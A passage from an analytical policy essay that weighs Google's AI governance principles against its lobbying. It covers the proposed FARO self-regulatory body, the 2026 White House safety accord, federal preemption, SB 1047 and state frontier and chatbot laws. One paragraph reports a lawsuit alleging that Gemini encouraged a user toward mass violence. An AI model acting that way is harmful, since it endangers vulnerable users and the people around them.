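For frontier models, however, the 2026 plan reverses Google's position. In 2024 Walker wanted the central body only to advise, but the new plan would have a central body make rules for developers, whatever industry their customers work in. NIST, which was to be the hub, now appears mainly as a possible author of the membership test. Google was right to change its position, because the most serious risks of a frontier model aren't specific to one industry, such as banking, medicine or transport.

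### Who would control the FARO?

The companies a FARO supervises would fund it and sit on its board. FINRA has a milder form of this problem. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single firm's fees matter much, and its rules require more public members than industry members on its board. A FARO might start with six members, each providing a sixth of the budget if they paid equal shares.

Competition between the members would help a little, since each lab has a reason to complain when a rival cuts corners. But they share an interest in rules that are cheap for them to follow, and perhaps in rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. Frazier raised the fear of a "regulatory moat" around the largest companies. Walker agreed that this was the right sort of question and said the designers should learn from existing bodies about boards and incentives, but he didn't commit Google to a particular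 safeguard. One obvious safeguard would be an independent majority on the board.

Both sides can cite FINRA's record. Its own review in 2009 found that its staff had received several credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford years before his multibillion-dollar fraud collapsed. But the SEC, a government agency, missed Bernard Madoff's even larger fraud despite repeated tips, so public control does not guarantee competence. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argued from financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026) that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

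Steele's point is a particular problem for the FARO. Google wants a private body partly because it could pay enough to attract experts. But the agency supervising that body would also need experts to judge whether its standards were sound or merely convenient, and the troubles at NIST's centre suggest that the government would struggle to provide them. A FARO would still need a capable public agency to supervise it, though that agency might have to hire fewer people.

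It is also unclear whether the scheme would be compulsory. Google's white paper describes its models for the FARO as bodies that "write and enforce binding rules on their members". Yet Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "voluntary", and the white paper specifies no penalty for a company that refuses one. Supporters can reply that voluntary schemes sometimes become mandatory. The power industry's reliability standards were voluntary until 2005, when Congress made them enforceable, two years after a blackout cut off about 50 million people in North America. This precedent suggests that a FARO's audits could eventually become compulsory, but that it might take a major failure first.

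Frazier opened the podcast by asking whether a FARO would be constitutional, but he and Walker never returned to the question. Since the 1930s the Supreme Court has stopped Congress from giving private parties regulatory power over their competitors, but has allowed private parties to assist a government agency that stays in charge. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied this idea to FINRA, temporarily barring it from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision.

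Google's design partly addresses this by giving the supervising agency an "ultimate veto". After the Alpine ruling, though, if the FARO ordered a lab to hold back a model, the agency might have to review the order before it took effect. That would be manageable but slower, and speed is one of Google's main arguments for a private body. Congress would probably also have to pass a law before anyone could force a company to join the FARO, as FINRA's powers rest on a 1938 statute.

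### What Washington has done with the idea

The White House first tried a voluntary approach. A June 2026 executive order invited developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models, with a 30-day review window. The order gave the government no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

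In July an AI FINRA seemed close to adoption. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draw up a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff began reviewing it. The plan had opponents near the president, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology. He complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Officials circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

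Trump chose a voluntary pact instead. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to monitor them, outside audits, and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but neither he nor Trump had yet released the text.

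In October Trump put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of AI policy. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and knows FINRA well from his time running the SEC. The task force soon told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Congress has done less. A House bill of 25 June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities in frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). But Duball described Congress as at an impasse, with Trump still opposed to federal legislation, and no law had created a FARO by early December.

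On 3 December the six signatories agreed that by 31 December 2026 each company would form a safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

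The accord includes outside audits, the part of Google's plan that was easiest to adopt, but omits the organisation that was supposed to turn them into regulation. Each company will choose its own auditor and write its own internal standards. Without a FARO or an agency to set a common standard, two companies could pass their audits while taking very different risks.

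## How do the principles compare with Google's lobbying?

In his seventh principle, "strive for alignment", Walker argued for national rules in place of hundreds of state bills. He also wanted those rules to match international standards, so that a company could build one product and sell it in many countries. Google has since lobbied on both issues.

### How preemption works

Federal law overrides state law under the US Constitution, so Congress can stop states from regulating a subject. The clearest way is to say so in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption, for example when a company can't obey both laws at once, or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave states no room to regulate. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued that a bill from Senators Young and Cantwell could displace state AI laws in the latter way, by having agencies help develop voluntary best practices.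 That seems doubtful, since voluntary practices would still leave states room to regulate.

Supporters of preemption argue that state laws can conflict and are expensive to comply with. A small developer that sells in every state needs lawyers to read every state's law, even if the laws turn out to be similar. Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition letter to Congress, asked for a temporary federal override to provide one predictable standard while Congress works on a lasting one. The number of bills can look alarming. An online tracker counted 781 pending AI bills just over two months into 2025, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025).

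But most bills never become law, and the laws that do pass may not conflict. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the stricter one. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, so a report within 72 hours satisfies both. State laws would conflict if, for example, one state required chatbot companies to keep copies of users' identity documents and another forbade it.

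The main argument against preemption is that Congress could remove state rules and then fail to write its own. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. California House Democrats objected, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. By November, House Republican leaders were considering preemption again, this time through the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*).

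*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a middle course. It would treat a developer that meets federal standards as meeting any state rule that is equally strict or weaker. States could still set stricter rules. This removes duplicate paperwork, but it leaves a large state free to set the rule for everybody, which is probably what developers fear most.

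### SB 1047: what Google said and what its trade groups said

California's SB 1047 was the first big test of Google's principles after Walker's post. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or carry out severe cyberattacks. The final version also required a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down, protection against theft and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The attorney general could have sued violators.

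Google opposed SB 1047 in its own name. It claimed in a letter to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported. Google declined to comment on the bill's whistleblower protections.

Trade groups representing Google and Meta also lobbied against SB 1047, according to Michigan Public (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent on behalf of several organisations, complained that the bill regulated "the technology itself" and called for a national approach. It compared developers to engine makers who would have to guarantee that nobody ever misused an engine. NetChoice, a trade association that has long had Google as a member, objected in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) that the bill regulated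 model development instead of misuse.

Google is not responsible for every sentence in such letters, but the complaints are close to Walker's second and seventh principles. The engine comparison was also unfair to the bill. The same alert acknowledged that SB 1047 required "reasonable care", which is the ordinary standard in negligence cases and much less than a guarantee.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Google thanked him and said it looked forward to working with his office and the federal government, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

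Google's opposition to SB 1047 was consistent with what Walker had published that June, but less consistent with what Google proposed two years later. The 2026 white paper calls for published safety frameworks, annual outside audits, security for unreleased models and a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 1047 had a version of all four. Google's plan leaves out the shutdown requirement and enforcement by the attorney general, so by 2026 its remaining disagreement with the bill was mostly about who should enforce such rules and what should happen to a company that breaks them.

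### The March 2025 submission

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on an AI Action Plan. Google sent its 12-page *Response* (2025) on 13 March. Four of its requests relate to the principles.

- **State laws.** Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. In 2024 Walker had only hinted at this.
- **Copyright.** Google defended fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions, partly because they avoid "lengthy negotiations" with the owners of data. The opt-out for website owners, which was half of Walker's third principle, is missing.
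- **Export controls.** Google wanted controls that protect national security without putting American firms at a disadvantage. It said a Biden-era rule on exporting AI chips placed "disproportionate burdens" on US cloud companies, of which it is one. Microsoft, a direct competitor, had said in January that it was confident it could comply fully, as EMEA Tribune noted.
- **Liability.** Google argued that whoever has most control over a step should be responsible for it, and that developers should not answer for misuse by customers or end users.

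Google's argument that liability should fall on whoever controls the risk is sensible. If a hospital buys a general model and uses it to rank emergency patients against the developer's instructions, the hospital is the one that could have prevented the harm. But this doesn't justify Google's blanket exemption for developers whose models are misused. Only the developer can train a model to refuse to help with a cyberattack, so if it skips that work and a customer then attacks a power station, the developer is partly responsible by the same test.

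The tone had also changed. Walker had called the Biden-era approach "thoughtful". Nine months later, Google told the new administration that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Much of the substance stayed the same, including reliance on existing sectoral rules and a technical role for NIST. Most of the changes suited both Google and the new White House.

Google also asked for preemption without proposing binding federal rules to replace the state laws. It wanted a national framework for frontier models, but the federal work it described consisted of voluntary evaluations, guidelines and research. If the federal government had done exactly what Google asked, the largest developers would have had fewer legal duties than before.

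### Has Google supported state frontier laws?

California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require audits. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Illinois went further on 6 July 2026 by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

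Google wrote in its 2026 white paper that "we have supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting. It didn't name any law, which makes the claim hard to check, because "supported" could mean publicly endorsing a bill before a vote or holding a friendly meeting after the outcome was clear.

The surrounding evidence does little to support the claim. TechNet, a lobbying group to which Google belongs, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a California State Assembly analysis, which cautioned that some groups' positions might not reflect recent changes. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly backed the Illinois bill by the time the state House passed it. Google did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring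 AI safety audits*.

Google's trade group NetChoice opposed the Illinois bill. Bos (2026) testified for the group on 26 May, in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that the bill's audit requirement created "an impossible compliance obligation on an unrealistic timeline". *Show Your Work* (2026), by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. They are very nearly the "procedural" audits that Google proposed in June and thought could start in the near term. NetChoice might reply that a legal deadline is different from a voluntary programme. Even so, its position conflicts with Google's on how practical these audits are.

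Google's statement may still be true, since a company can want federal rules and still accept a decent state law in the meantime. But the statement is weak evidence unless Google names the bills.

### The federal preemption bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the most detailed preemption proposal, a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would block state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, and state attorneys general could enforce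 the new federal standards.

This division fits Walker's second principle well, since it would leave states to regulate roughly what AI produces. The draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Google told the White House in 2025 that it opposed overly broad disclosure requirements.

NetChoice welcomed the draft, while Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called it disastrous. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought it was the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but that it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed its sweeping preemption. Meanwhile, the White House was offering to support bills on children's safety and deepfakes in return for preemption, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

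Google's white paper, from the same month, takes no position on any of these bills. It says the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security, which is softer than the March 2025 demand. Google has been much more specific elsewhere. PPC Land's *Google backs 14 bipartisan bills to shield US workers* reports that it endorsed 14 federal bills on AI and work, which mostly concern data, training and adoption. One exception is the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital copies of people's voices and faces. YouTube, which Google owns, supports it even though it would give platforms new duties.

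### Chatbot laws in the states

States kept legislating while Congress argued. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) found that many state chatbot bills had heavy industry input. Some became law in 2026 with wording that exempts most of the popular chatbots.

The disclosure rules for children in Arizona's bill cover only "an account holder who is a minor", according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. A company would not have to give the extra disclosures to a 14-year-old who uses a free chatbot without signing in, even if her questions about homework make her age obvious. Hawaii's bill is broader, and applies when the company knows or is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. Safety advocates and the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, both criticised such provisions, but for different reasons.

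In its white paper, Google asks for federal rules to protect children who use chatbots. If the state laws that the industry helped write exempt products like Gemini, the lobbying conflicts with that policy. Google has a direct stake in the details of these laws. The family of a Florida man who died by suicide sued the company in March 2026, alleging that Gemini had encouraged him to commit acts of mass violence. Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline.

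### Europe

In a speech at the European Business Summit, Walker urged Europe to aim for "the best AI rules, not the first AI rules", as Digital Watch's *Google's chief legal officer calls for pro-innovation EU AI rules* reported. He was more positive at an event in Washington, where he said international alignment was going "surprisingly well" and cited Europe's new rules as one example, according to The Hill's *Google global affairs chief says global alignment on AI 'going surprisingly well'*.

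By March 2025 Google was asking the US government to "combat restrictive foreign AI barriers" and criticising the disclosure rules under consideration in the EU. It also proposed that a developer's home government, which for Google is the American one, should test the developer's most sensitive models and that other countries should accept the results, so that companies could "test once, run everywhere". This would be efficient, but it changes what alignment means. A regulator in Brussels would be asked to trust a test that the US government designed and ran, whereas a shared standard requires countries to agree on the test.

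Google nonetheless signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits developers of the most advanced models to assess serious risks, report to the EU's AI Office and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. When Walker announced the signing, he worried that the Act and the code could slow AI in Europe by departing from EU copyright law, delaying approvals and imposing requirements that expose trade secrets.

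Google could have refused to sign, as Meta did. But signing was a smaller concession than it looks, because the AI Act's legal duties apply to companies whether or not they sign, and signatories get a clearer path to showing that they comply.

In 2026 the EU postponed some of the Act's duties, including those for high-risk systems. CCIA Europe, a trade group whose members include Google, had called for a pause in June 2025. Walker did not ask for a pause when he announced the signing a month later, so CCIA's request is weak evidence of what Google wanted.

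### What the lobbying figures can tell

Google reports spending more than $10 million a year on lobbying in Washington and several million euros a year on lobbying EU institutions. Besides AI, these totals cover lobbying on many other subjects, including competition law, tax, privacy, advertising and cloud contracts. Google's US filings list the subjects but don't divide the money among them, and lobbying in state capitals such as Sacramento is reported in separate state registers. The figures show that Google has the means to press its views, but not how much it spent on any one principle.

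Research on corporate influence is more informative about companies' methods than about Google itself. For a 2024 paper on regulatory capture, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a main channel of industry influence, and 13 named advocacy. A list of principles for lawmakers is a fair example of agenda-setting, since it suggests which questions to ask before anyone has drafted a bill. The paper recorded the experts' impressions and did not measure whether industry influence changed any law.

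### Policy view or commercial interest?

A simple way to start is to ask what each principle would cost Google and what it would spare it.

| Principle | What it could cost Google | What it could spare Google |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible innovation | Very little | Some research costs, through public funding |
| 2. Outputs | Responsibility for harm from its own products | Rules on training and testing |
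| 3. Copyright | Training data from sites that opt out | Licence fees for public web pages |
| 4. Existing laws | New duties on child safety and watermarks, as of 2026 | A general AI statute |
| 5. Existing agencies | Dealing with many regulators | A licensing agency for models |
| 6. Hub and spoke | Little in 2024; fees and audits under the FARO | Orders from a central regulator, until 2026 |
| 7. Alignment | Strict national rules, if Congress passes them | Separate state rules and repeated foreign tests |

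In 2024 the savings were larger than the costs in nearly every row of the table. This could be because Google wrote the list to protect its business, or because its staff sincerely believed that heavy regulation of AI was a mistake. A company that believes this will also favour rules that happen to be cheap for it, so the table can't separate the two explanations.

Commercial interest and sincere belief in the principles are easiest to tell apart where they predict different positions. Someone who mainly wanted good national rules would worry about removing state laws before federal ones existed, but Google asked for preemption in March 2025 without raising that concern. Someone who thought website owners deserved an opt-out would mention it to a friendly administration as well as to a sceptical Congress, but Google left it out. Both omissions fit commercial interest better.

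Some evidence also supports reading the principles as sincere. Google was arguing for sectoral, application-based rules well before SB 1047, so it did not invent the view to defeat that bill. It signed the European code when Meta wouldn't. Its 2026 proposals would require it to spend money and staff time and would expose its safety work to outsiders.

Google may well have changed its mind because the models became more dangerous, as Walker says, but the change had also become much cheaper to make. By June 2026, when it made those proposals, California and New York had already passed laws requiring safety frameworks, and Illinois was about to require audits. A federal version would therefore have added less to Google's costs than it would have in 2024, and a single national regulator would have been more valuable to the company.
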